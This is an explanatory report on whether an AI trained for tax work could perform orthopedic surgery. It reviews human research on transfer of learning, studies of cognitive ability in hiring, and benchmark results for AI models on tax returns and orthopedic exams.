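# Could an AI trained as a tax accountant do orthopedic surgery? How expertise transfers between fields

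## What does the question ask, and what do the two jobs require?

Transfer is the effect that learning one task or field has on performance, or speed of learning, in another. Educational psychologists have long studied it, and it now has practical importance in artificial intelligence because developers build single models that do many kinds of skilled work. The question in this report is whether an AI that does the work of an expert tax accountant could also do orthopedic surgery, the treatment of injured and diseased bones and joints, with no knowledge specific to orthopedics.

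The question is unclear partly because "general" intelligence can mean two things. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, defines the term as the goal of a machine whose competence carries over to arbitrary tasks, unlike a narrow system that can only translate or play a game well. The definition includes both learning new skills efficiently and applying knowledge in a new setting without retraining. A bright thirty-year-old accountant could show the first ability by going to medical school, but no accountant could perform surgery without retraining.

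The answer matters for forecasting AI abilities. If skill transfers widely, a model that becomes expert in one profession should become expert in most others at about the same time. Otherwise, models will gain abilities one field at a time.

### Four questions in one

"An AI trained as a tax accountant" could describe four quite different machines.

The first is a tax-only system, which has learned only from tax statutes, forms, rulings and client files. Hip operations would appear in that material almost only as a medical expense that a client may be able to deduct, so the system could not treat a hip. Many people who answer the question with a quick "no" seem to have this kind of system in mind, but the leading developers do not build their models this way.

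Developers build something closer to the second machine, the broad model. They train it on text from every field, including medicine, and then train it further for tax work. It has processed more orthopedic writing than any surgeon could read. If it answers a question about hip fractures well, it probably learned the answer from orthopedic textbooks, and the tax training may have added nothing. A good score from this model is therefore weak evidence of transfer, even if the model is useful.

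Testing whether reasoning can stand in for knowledge would require a version of the broad model trained without any orthopedic material. Developers already filter training data for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge as one use of data filtering. Orthopedics would be hard to filter out, because broken legs appear in novels, match reports and insurance disputes, and somebody would have to decide whether general anatomy, veterinary surgery or the engineering of loaded beams counts. A loose filter would leave much of the answer in the data, while a very strict one would also remove a good deal of biology and mechanics, so the model's failure would prove less than it seemed to.

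The fourth machine is the model with no orthopedic training at the start but with the chance to study and practice before it is tested, like every future surgeon at eighteen. A flat "no" is hard to defend in principle for this machine. The open questions are how long it would take to learn, how many cases it would need, and what it would use for hands.

### How developers make a model

All four versions of the question depend on what the model was trained on and when. A large language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust the values so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, points out that the result is odd, because a model fresh from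 pretraining does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of Italy, it may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Most commonly, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. For tax work, the examples might be client files paired with finished returns. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of its own answers, each marked to show which answer people preferred.

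The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and developers adjust it toward the attempts that score well. *What Broke & Why* concentrates on RL in which a program does the scoring by checking whether a mathematical answer matches or whether software passes its tests. A task that a program can check automatically and with few resources is called a verifiable task. Much of a tax return qualifies, since the tax due on a given set of facts is a number, and a developer could generate thousands of practice clients. Hip care is a poor fit because the result takes months to show and depends on much besides the surgeon.

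These later stages aren't designed to erase what the model learned during pretraining, so the broad model retains information about bones after its tax training.

Some learning also happens after training ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field from learning during training toward learning when someone queries the model. The simplest form is in-context learning, in which the model learns from material in its input without being changed itself. For example, a user can paste in the instructions for a tax form that came out last week, and the model can fill in the form. It can't do this in a new conversation unless the instructions are supplied again.

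An accountant who moves from personal returns to payroll taxes relies on near transfer, which occurs between similar tasks. Moving from tax returns to hip surgery would require far transfer, between tasks that share little on the surface. Transfer can also be zero, or it can be negative, as when a habit that helps in one job does harm in another. Waiting until every document has arrived is good practice when preparing tax returns, but it is harmful when a patient's condition worsens with each day in bed.

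Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one trainee becomes safe at hip replacement after 40 operations and another after 120, the first is three times as sample-efficient. For an AI, sample efficiency matters most where experience is scarce, and there are far fewer hip operations to learn from than there is text.

### What the two licenses demand

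In the United States, anyone with a preparer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may prepare federal tax returns for pay, according to the agency's *Understanding tax return preparer credentials and qualifications*. Only attorneys, certified public accountants (CPAs) and enrolled agents may represent any client they choose in an audit or an appeal. An enrolled agent must pass a three-part exam on tax planning, return preparation and representation, and complete 72 hours of continuing education every three years.

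The CPA license is the fuller qualification. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) describes three model routes set out by the national association of state licensing boards. All three require the same CPA exam. A candidate can earn a graduate degree in accounting and work for one year, earn a bachelor's degree plus 30 extra credits and work for one year, or, under a rule introduced in 2025, earn only a bachelor's degree and work for two years. Each state must adopt the new route separately, and about 42 had done so by June 2026, according to *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025), a running tally by the trade publication CFO Dive. Each route takes a full-time student about six years from the start of college.

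An orthopedic surgeon needs 13 to 14 years of higher education, according to ExploreHealthCareers' *Orthopedic Surgeon, Except Pediatric*. The last five are a residency, which is supervised hospital practice after medical school. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programs, sets that five-year length.

It also requires a minimum number of operations. ACGME's *Setting Case Minimum Numbers* (2024) lists minimums for seven areas of the body that add up to 1,205 procedures, including 285 on the pelvis and hip, 300 on the thighbone and knee, and 50 on the spine. Within those totals, some common operations have their own minimums: 60 operations for fractures at the top of the thighbone, 50 first-time hip replacements, and 50 first-time knee replacements. Another 150 cases, not counted in the 1,205, must be fractures or dislocations set by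 manipulation, without surgery.

These figures need some care. They count procedures, and one patient can supply several; ACGME's *Case Minimum Changes* (2024) gives the example of a neck fusion across three levels of the spine, which counts three times. The council is phasing the minimums in and will issue no citations over them for the first two years, although, as Wongworawat (2026), in *Orthopaedic Surgery Update*, explains, its annual review of the country's 209 orthopedic residencies does look at the logs. Nor did an experiment produce the numbers. The committee worked from existing logs, surveys of program directors and young surgeons, and focus groups, and ACGME concedes that nobody yet knows how many repetitions make a surgeon competent at a given operation. (Studies of surgeons' learning curves bear on that more directly.)

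Still, the model rules for CPAs require an examination and a length of time at work, but no minimum number of returns. The surgeons' rules require both of those and a minimum number of procedures done by hand. Some of the difference surely reflects the stakes, since a surgeon can't undo a cut the way an accountant can amend a return, so 1,205 shouldn't be read as a measure of how much harder surgery is to learn.

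### Facts, judgment and physical skill

Both sets of rules are meant to ensure that practitioners have domain-specific knowledge, the part of competence that belongs to one field and that people learn from its material or practice. This knowledge has three components, and a model could have one without the others.

Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to write down. Tax facts include rates, deadlines and the definition of a dependent. An orthopedic surgeon needs to know, for example, that a displaced break through the neck of the thighbone can cut off the blood supply to the ball of the hip joint. This is one reason surgeons often replace the joint in older patients instead of pinning the bone.

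Judgment is the ability to decide well when the facts allow more than one answer. An accountant uses it on a deduction that the law might or might not allow, and a surgeon on a frail patient who might not survive the anesthetic. Tax work therefore involves more than looking up rules. Robert Harris, one of several new accounting graduates interviewed by CFO Dive, quoted his father, also an accountant, as saying that the money in the profession is in judgment, not journal entries. Accountants, like surgeons, also learn part of their trade by practicing it. Matt Landon, another of the graduates, said that a three-month internship had felt like twelve months of education.

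The two jobs differ in the physical skill they require. A surgeon has to feel a drill pass through the far wall of a bone and stop. Accountants need no comparable skill, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2024 that 73.8 percent of accountants and auditors could telework. The surgeons' certifying board assesses residents through a program called Knowledge, Skills, and Behavior. Its categories do not exactly match the three used here, but the board evidently does not trust a test of knowledge to measure skills and behavior.

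### One tax return and one broken hip

A hypothetical retired woman of 78 needs her tax return prepared and, the same winter, falls and breaks her hip. The table follows both jobs from the first meeting to the last. The tax column draws on the duties listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. The hip column takes the general task list in O*NET's *Orthopedic Surgeons, Except Pediatric* and applies it to her case. O*NET is the US government's database of occupations.

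| Step | Tax return | Broken hip | Shared ability | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First meeting | Ask about income and changes in the year; read last year's return | Ask about the fall, illnesses, medicines and allergies; read the medical record | Interviewing, reading records | Knowing which answers matter |
| 2. Examination | Check statements against accounts; look for gaps | Examine the leg and the patient's general condition; order and read X-rays and blood tests | Noticing what does not fit | Touch; reading images of bone |
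| 3. Classification | Settle filing status and types of income | Identify where the bone broke and how far it moved | Applying rules to a case | The rules themselves |
| 4. Decision | Choose deductions; decide whether to claim a doubtful one | Decide whether to operate, how soon, and whether to repair or replace | Weighing risks | The size of each risk |
| 5. Discussion | Explain the choices; obtain a signature | Explain the operation and the alternatives; obtain consent | Explaining options | Talking with a patient in pain |
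| 6. Preparation | Assemble forms and figures | Prescribe antibiotics; check sterility and equipment; brief the staff | Planning, following a checklist | Sterile technique; directing a surgical team |
| 7. Execution | Compute the tax and file | Open the hip, then fix the bone or replace the joint | Very little | Nearly everything |
| 8. Follow-up | Answer letters from the tax agency; amend if necessary | Check the wound, the X-rays and the patient's walking; treat complications | Comparing results with expectations | Recognizing infection or a loose implant |

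Seven of the eight rows show a shared ability, but that doesn't make a good accountant nearly a surgeon. The remaining row covers what the patient came to the hospital for, and in the other seven, the shared ability depends on knowledge specific to one field. Row 4 is the clearest case. Weighing risks is a general skill, and the accountant may be better at it than many doctors. To use it here, though, the accountant would have to know roughly how often a repaired hip fails in a woman of 78, how often a replaced one does, and how much a week's delay would harm her.

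The rules in row 3 also differ in origin. Legislators and officials wrote the tax rules, which are in principle written down in full. The rules for classifying fractures summarize what surgeons saw happen to earlier patients.

In row 7, the two jobs differ in timing as well as tools. An accountant can recompute a return twenty times before filing it, but a surgeon has already cut into the patient and has minutes to respond if there is unexpected bleeding or the implant splits the bone.

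The table also suggests that "doing orthopedic surgery" is too broad a phrase. Of the fifteen tasks that O*NET lists for the occupation, only a handful require the surgeon to use an instrument. Most of the others, such as analyzing a patient's history, interpreting an image, prescribing treatment or referring a patient elsewhere, consist largely of taking in information and making a decision. A model without a body could attempt those tasks, and might do them well, even if it couldn't operate.

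## How far does expertise carry from one field to another in people?

Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether practicing an ability in one setting improves it in every setting, and most of their results suggest that it does not. If it did, a good accountant would start medical school already partly trained, because accounting and surgery share abilities such as weighing risks. Schools once relied on a similar idea, and teachers defended Latin partly as exercise for a pupil's memory and reasoning.

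### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practice a small clerical skill and tested them on similar tasks before and after. One participant spent about 250 minutes marking verbs on pages of English. The time for a practice set fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the same person's time fell by only about 4 percent, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

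Even small gains on the second test may not come from training. Eight people who did no training between the tests took 5 to 14 percent less time on the second, although they missed more words.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, after people trained on words containing *e* and *s*, their accuracy improved most on other letter pairs that included one of those two letters. The experiments were rough, as both men admitted, and some had a single participant. The theory is also loose, because somebody has to decide what counts as an element. Tax work and surgery share a good deal if "weighing risks" is an element, but almost nothing if the elements are particular facts and movements.

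### Chess positions and a tumor

William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 chess experiments suggest that much of expertise is specific to one field. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that masters keep a small one. The advantage came from familiar groups of pieces learned over years of play, not from a better memory in general. The master could remember a castled king and its pawns as one thing instead of four or five. An accountant may see a problem in a balance sheet just as quickly, but the patterns learned from balance sheets would not help with reading an X-ray.

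People often fail to notice that a principle they know applies in another field, even though general principles ought to transfer more easily than patterns. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this in 1980 with a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but a beam strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only about one person in ten found it unaided. Other participants first read a story about a general who splits his army and sends small groups down several roads to converge on a fortress. About 30 percent of them solved the puzzle, and the figure rose to about 75 percent when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Without the hint, most people did not think to use an idea they had read minutes earlier. In later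 experiments, Gick and Holyoak got more people to make the connection without a hint by having them compare two such stories first.

In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a finer scheme than "near" and "far". It grades the distance between learning and use on six dimensions: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting, and medium (written or hands-on, for example). It also covers what a person learned, how the experimenter measures improvement, and whether the person has to recognize unprompted that the old skill applies. Gick and Holyoak's readers applied what they had read to a very different subject, but they did so in the same room, on paper and within minutes. An accountant in an operating room would be far from the tax office on nearly every dimension, and would get no hint that an old skill applied.

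### Attempts to train the mind in general

People might also gain broad skill by strengthening memory or reasoning directly. Companies sell "brain training" on this promise, and enthusiasts have made similar claims for chess and music lessons. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Practice on working-memory tasks improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 of a standard deviation. The estimate fell to 0.19 after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and kept only studies in which the comparison group also did something demanding.

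Far transfer fell to about zero after the same correction. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, report average effects of 0.04 to 0.19 for the various programs before correction and −0.03 to 0.02 afterward, and conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist."

Many researchers in the field are more hopeful. Some object that the programs differ and should be judged separately, an argument Gobet and Sala trace to a 2019 paper by 48 of these researchers. Gobet and Sala reply that the results vary no more than would be expected by chance. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Gobet and Sala's own data on music lessons, found a significant effect. It attributed their earlier null result partly to their leaving out near-transfer scores for some groups but not others.

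Even if Gobet and Sala are right, their evidence comes from fairly short courses, not ten years in a profession, and the outcome was usually a test score. Practice in one field might not make a person better at another on the first day, but it could still help them learn it faster. Thorndike and Woodworth noted this possibility in 1901, but their experiments did not test it.

### Case specificity in medicine

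Researchers have also studied how well skill transfers within medicine, from one case to another. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced physicians work through cases, some with actors playing the patients. They were looking for a general diagnostic skill that was stronger in the best doctors, but doctors with outstanding reputations reasoned much like the others, forming a few hypotheses within minutes and then checking them. A doctor who did well on one case could easily do badly on the next. Medical educators call this case specificity, and later studies have typically found a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on any two cases.

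The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to relate a test's length to its reliability, gives the number of cases an exam needs. If scores on two cases correlate at 0.2, the exam needs 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target when a license is at stake. If they correlate at 0.1, it needs 36. An examiner can therefore learn very little about a doctor from one case, but a score on 16 cases predicts the score on another 16 fairly well, so the scores must partly reflect something general. This may be reasoning skill, or some doctors may simply have studied more conditions than others.

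Gaps in knowledge can't fully explain the weak correlations, either. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues found in 2006 that scores varied more between questions about the same patient than between patients, which suggests that some of the apparent specificity is ordinary noise in testing. Still, these doctors had all gone through medical school, and success with one patient was a poor guide to success with the next. An accountant's skill at finding errors in a set of books would have to carry across a much wider gap to be useful in surgery.

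### The case for general ability

The best evidence that competence is more than a set of separate, local skills comes from hiring. Scores on tests of general cognitive ability predict performance in a very wide range of jobs, though researchers disagree about how well. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation with job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reports 0.22, based only on studies from this century, with 40,740 people in total.

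Suppose an employer picks two workers at random and predicts that the one with the higher test score does the job better. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the prediction is right about 67 percent of the time when the correlation between them is 0.51, 60 percent when it is 0.31 and 57 percent when it is 0.22.

Much of the dispute is about a correction for "range restriction". Researchers usually have performance data only for people an employer has hired. If the employer hired mainly high scorers, the scores bunch together, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Hunter estimated that the spread of scores within a given job was only 0.67 times the spread in the whole workforce. Correcting for unreliable supervisor ratings raises a raw correlation of 0.25 to 0.32, and then correcting for range restriction with Hunter's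 figure raises it to 0.45.

However, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that about 80 percent of the studies tested people already in the job. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them, so hiring should have barely narrowed their range of scores, and a large correction for narrowing would inflate the result.

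Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Hunter used the spread of scores recorded for each group of workers rather than guessing, and that this spread was narrower than the workforce's, whatever the reason. They put the correlation at 0.58 or 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs, depending on the method of correction, and at 0.25 or 0.39 for unskilled jobs. The raw correlations are 0.32 and 0.13, respectively. With or without correction, ability matters more in complex work.

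How researchers measure performance also matters. In their 2023 commentary *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of skill. In one US Army project, mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with a measure of soldiering skill that included knowledge tests and hands-on tests. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) restates the case for such testing.

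For an accountant who wants to become a surgeon, performance in training matters more than ratings on the job, and its link to reasoning ability is more robust. Cucina and Hayes report uncorrected correlations of about 0.41 between tests of verbal or quantitative reasoning and performance in training. Able people do tend to learn new work faster. It is less certain how far this holds among surgeons, because only 4 percent of the studies behind the 0.51 figure covered jobs that required a degree, and everyone who reaches a surgical residency has already passed several rounds of academic selection.

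These findings don't show that ability can replace knowledge. In the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues, structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40) predict performance better than general ability does. Cucina and Hayes reply that knowledge tests partly measure ability, with a correlation of about 0.50 between the two. That correlation would be expected if able people learn more from the same training, but they would still need the training.

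### Transfer or fast learning?

A few people qualify in both law and medicine and do well at both. One explanation is that legal training sharpened their diagnoses. Sala and colleagues prefer a simpler one, that people with high cognitive ability learn most things faster and would have become good doctors without the law degree. Such examples can't show which explanation is right, however many there are, because they fit both. This is a selection problem, because people who master two fields are not a random sample.

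Random assignment would separate the two explanations. Of 300 people about to start surgical training, a lottery would send 100 to work in tax for two years and 100 to an equally demanding job that has little in common with tax, such as translation. The other 100 would start surgery at once. Researchers would test everyone on their first day of surgical training, then count how many cases each person needs to reach a fixed standard. The lottery makes the groups roughly equal in ability, so if the tax group starts ahead of the translators or needs fewer cases, the tax work has transferred. If both groups beat the people who started at once, the cause may be two more years of age or of any hard work. If all three groups perform alike, fast learning is the better explanation for the all-rounders.

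Nobody is likely to run this experiment on people. It is much more practical with AI models, because a developer can copy a model, train the copy on tax and compare it with the original.

### Outsiders with an AI assistant

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant can make up for missing expertise. Employees of IG, a British financial trading company, outlined and then wrote an article for the company's website, a task its web analysts normally do. Marketing specialists did related work, while the technology specialists (software developers and data scientists) had no background in it. The researchers gave AI tools to a random selection of participants, and the company graded the results from 1 to 5.

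| Group | People | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 or 3.42 |

With AI, the outsiders' outlines were as good as the analysts'. The marketing specialists' articles were nearly as good as the analysts' too, but the technology specialists' articles were not. Two published accounts disagree about the technology specialists' score. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 with AI, while *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. On the second account, AI did not improve the quality of their writing, though it saved time. Across all groups, average writing time fell from 87 minutes to 22.

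The researchers attribute the pattern to "knowledge distance", the gap between a worker's expertise and what the task requires. Interviews suggest how this gap hurt the work. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, describe technology specialists who edited the AI's draft as if it were technical documentation. They cut phrases they took for marketing spin, removed the lines inviting readers to act, and made articles too short to rank well in search engines. Others, according to Harvard Business Review, pasted in what the AI suggested. Neither group could tell which parts of a draft were good.

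The study is small, with only 12 web analysts divided between two conditions, so a close match between their average and the marketers' could be luck. It also dates from 2024, and AI systems write much better now. Grading the AI's unedited draft would help show whether the weakness lay in the AI or in the person using it. If a current model's unedited draft scored 4.2, the technology specialists would do best not to edit it.

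Outsiders themselves may be more positive. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers working across two fields said that AI helped them most in the field they knew less well. One found little new in operations management, her own subject, but said that the AI was teaching her labor economics. These are participants' own impressions, and outsiders have trouble noticing errors in an answer. Still, both findings could be correct, because learning about a field is a different use of AI from producing finished work in it.

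### Which human limits would an AI have?

Some reasons accountants don't become surgeons have nothing to do with whether expertise transfers. Surgical training takes well over a decade of a person's limited working life, and people forget skills they don't use. Developers, by contrast, can train a model on tax and medicine together, then run as many copies as they can afford. The scarcity of people who are expert in both fields is therefore poor evidence that one AI could not be expert in both.

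The evidence on general ability is also encouraging for a model that may study orthopedics before its test. Able people learn new work faster, and an able model might too, although the human correlations describe differences among people and needn't hold for a machine. (AI models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, which raises the selection problem again.)

The findings on chess and case specificity are more relevant to a tax-only system, or to a broad model with orthopedics removed. The chess master did well because of thousands of memorized positions, and doctors' performance still varied from case to case even after medical school. Speed and a perfect memory don't help with material the learner has never seen.

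A model may share two other human weaknesses. Gick and Holyoak's readers had the information they needed to solve the tumor problem but failed to use it, and a broad model could have learned a useful principle from engineering and not apply it to a fractured hip. The technology specialists at IG made good drafts worse because they did not know what a good article looked like. An AI that planned an operation without orthopedic knowledge would have the same trouble checking its own plan, even if it reread the plan twenty times.

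## How well do today's general models do at tax work and at orthopedics?

A general model has learned from orthopedic textbooks during pretraining, so unlike the AI accountant, it has relevant facts for planning an operation. On written orthopedic exams, general models from 2025 scored about as well as surgeons in their last year of residency, or better. Leading models from 2026 still make mistakes on many tax returns unless they can write and test software for the job.

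### Complete tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* tests only how well models calculate tax returns. The model receives everything a taxpayer would supply and has to produce the finished return. When the test came out in July 2025, the best models got fewer than a third of the returns right.

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on its 51 returns, for which CPAs had written the answers. The table shows the percentage of returns that were entirely correct for tax year 2025.

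| Model (developer) | Alone | With web search | Program, one draft | Program, self-repaired | Program, Law and Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 6 | not reported | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |

In the last three columns, the model turned the official forms and instructions into a program, which then computed the returns. The model either wrote the program once or repaired it after seeing errors on separate practice returns. Law and Order, the researchers' own method, traces each error to one box on the form, but plain self-repair worked better for three of these four models.

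Working alone, GPT-6 filled in 83.2 percent of the boxes correctly but got only 38 percent of the returns entirely right. If its mistakes fell at random, a return with 20 boxes would be entirely right about 3 percent of the time, so the mistakes must cluster in some of the returns. That makes sense, because one wrong entry makes every later figure that depends on it wrong too.

The gain from web search suggests that the models were also missing some current rules. For 2025, for example, the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes is $40,000, and it shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, to a minimum of $10,000. A household with an income of $550,000 therefore has a cap of $25,000, which a model could not work out from the previous year's rules.

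The perfect scores need a small caution because the comparison may not be quite like for like. Every percentage in the first two columns is a multiple of 2, which fits 50 returns, while every percentage in the other three is a multiple of 2.5, which fits 40. Relying on a program is reasonable, though, since accountants use tax software too.

*TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, comes closer to an accountant's job. Its 55 invented taxpayers cover 63 tax issues, and the model starts with only part of each taxpayer's information. To get the rest, it has to identify what is missing and question a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what the model asks. Claude Opus 5.5 filled in every key box correctly most often, in 64.0 percent of cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome most often, in 81.8 percent. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses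 was 5.2 times its average, even though it must have learned a great deal about medicine in pretraining.

Both sets of results cover only models, so it is hard to say how far the models fall short of a person. Human preparers also make plenty of mistakes. In 2014, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office visited 19 paid preparers, and only two calculated the correct refund. The sample was small and included only commercial preparers, and a good CPA would presumably do better.

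Models do well on standalone tax questions. The top score on Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026) was 80.38 percent in September, and the company has retired the test because scores have leveled off. Longer bookkeeping work has been harder. In 2025, the accounting company Penrose had models close a year of a real software firm's books, one month at a time. The best models' figures were close to the accountants' at first, but errors accumulated, and by the end of the year the figures were off by roughly 15 percent. Those models are now well out of date.

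### Orthopedic exams and X-rays

Orthopedic residents in the United States take the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination every year. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, averaged 54.3 percent on the 2020 to 2022 exams, about the level of a first-year resident. GPT-4 scored 69.1 percent in one study, and 77.8 percent when the researchers added written descriptions of the images. The review *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* describes another study, in which GPT-4 scored 49 percent on 260 questions from the 2019 exam. Residents averaged 53 to 72 percent on that exam, depending on their year of training.

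*Performance of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination* (2026) tested two later general models on 412 questions in the style of the 2023 and 2024 exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.1 percent right and GPT-5 got 76.0 percent, according to the survey *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*. Published averages for fifth-year residents are 74.2 to 75.3 percent. With 412 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so only Gemini clearly outscored the residents.

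Scores are higher when the questions have no images. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 702 text-only questions. GPT-4 got 69.7 percent right. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to work through problems step by step before answering, got 93.6 percent overall and about 86 percent on the hardest questions. The questions came from the free section of a public website, so some may have been in the models' training data. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because 44 percent of the questions came from exams from 2007 to 2013, which GPT-4 could also have memorized.

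Images remain a weakness. On the 412-question test, Gemini scored 87.2 percent on text-only questions and 74.2 percent on questions with an image, while GPT-5 scored 79.8 and 71.6 percent. *Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination*, which kept the original X-rays in the Polish orthopedic exam, also found relatively many wrong answers on radiology questions. *Large language models in radiology exams* reports better results. On 20 questions about bones, joints and muscles, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got 18 right, GPT-5 got 16 and xAI's Grok 4 got 14, while third-year radiology residents averaged 15.5. With so few questions, a difference of two or three could easily be luck.

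Systems built only to read X-rays have a stronger record at finding fractures. They learn from thousands of images that doctors labeled. In 2022, Rachel Kuo and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found no significant difference in accuracy between such systems and clinicians. But these systems can't choose a treatment or explain one to a patient.

An exam also makes treatment planning easier than it is in practice. A question about the 78-year-old woman with the broken hip would state her age, where the bone broke and how far it moved, and list four or five treatments to choose from. Her surgeon has to collect those facts and think of the options. Shreya Johri and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 and other models diagnosed less accurately when they had to question a simulated patient than when they read the same case as a written summary. Those models are old too, but the result is a reason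 to suspect that a score of 93.6 percent on an exam overstates how well a model would plan a real patient's treatment.

### Specialist and general models in medicine

If a model's medical ability came mainly from medical training, a model trained for medicine should beat a general model of similar size, and at first it did. In 2020, a small model that Microsoft researchers trained only on biomedical abstracts did better on biomedical language tasks than similar models that had started from general text. Med-PaLM 2, a much larger general model that Google fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 percent in 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

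Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft beat that score with GPT-4, a general model, without training it further. For each new question, their method, Medprompt, finds similar practice questions and adds them to the input, along with reasoning that GPT-4 has written for them. GPT-4 then reasons through the new question step by step several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most frequent answer. GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent this way, making 27 percent fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2.

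This mostly elicited knowledge that GPT-4 already had from pretraining, although the practice questions supplied some medical material. The same method raised GPT-4's scores on exams in other fields, including accounting and law. So a technique for answering exam questions carried over from medicine to accounting, though it drew on different knowledge in each field.

Medprompt left open whether medical training would have improved GPT-4 itself. Daniel Jeong and colleagues took up that question in 2024 by comparing medically adapted models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one can disadvantage the other. When prompts included a few examples before each question, the medical version was clearly better in 12.1 percent of comparisons and clearly worse in 38.2 percent. The rest showed no clear difference.

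The gap has not reopened since. OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, scored about 96 percent on MedQA in late 2024 without Medprompt. *OpenEvidence performs at similar levels compared to current and previous GPT models* (Javid, Driessche and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, an AI tool made for doctors, had no clear advantage over GPT models on orthopedic training questions.

These comparisons show that a little more medical text adds little to a model that has already learned from a great deal of it. GPT-4's training included medicine, and it was a far larger model than most of the specialist medical models. The results don't show how well it would do without any medical text, so they aren't evidence that learning about other subjects makes a model good at medicine.

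### Work across 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval extends the comparison to 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of the time in December 2025, and OpenAI's updated results put the top model at about 74 percent. The 44 occupations include accountants but not surgeons, because OpenAI chose occupations in which people work mostly on computers. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do across the whole range of human jobs.

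AI does much worse on two other tests. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and the AI succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

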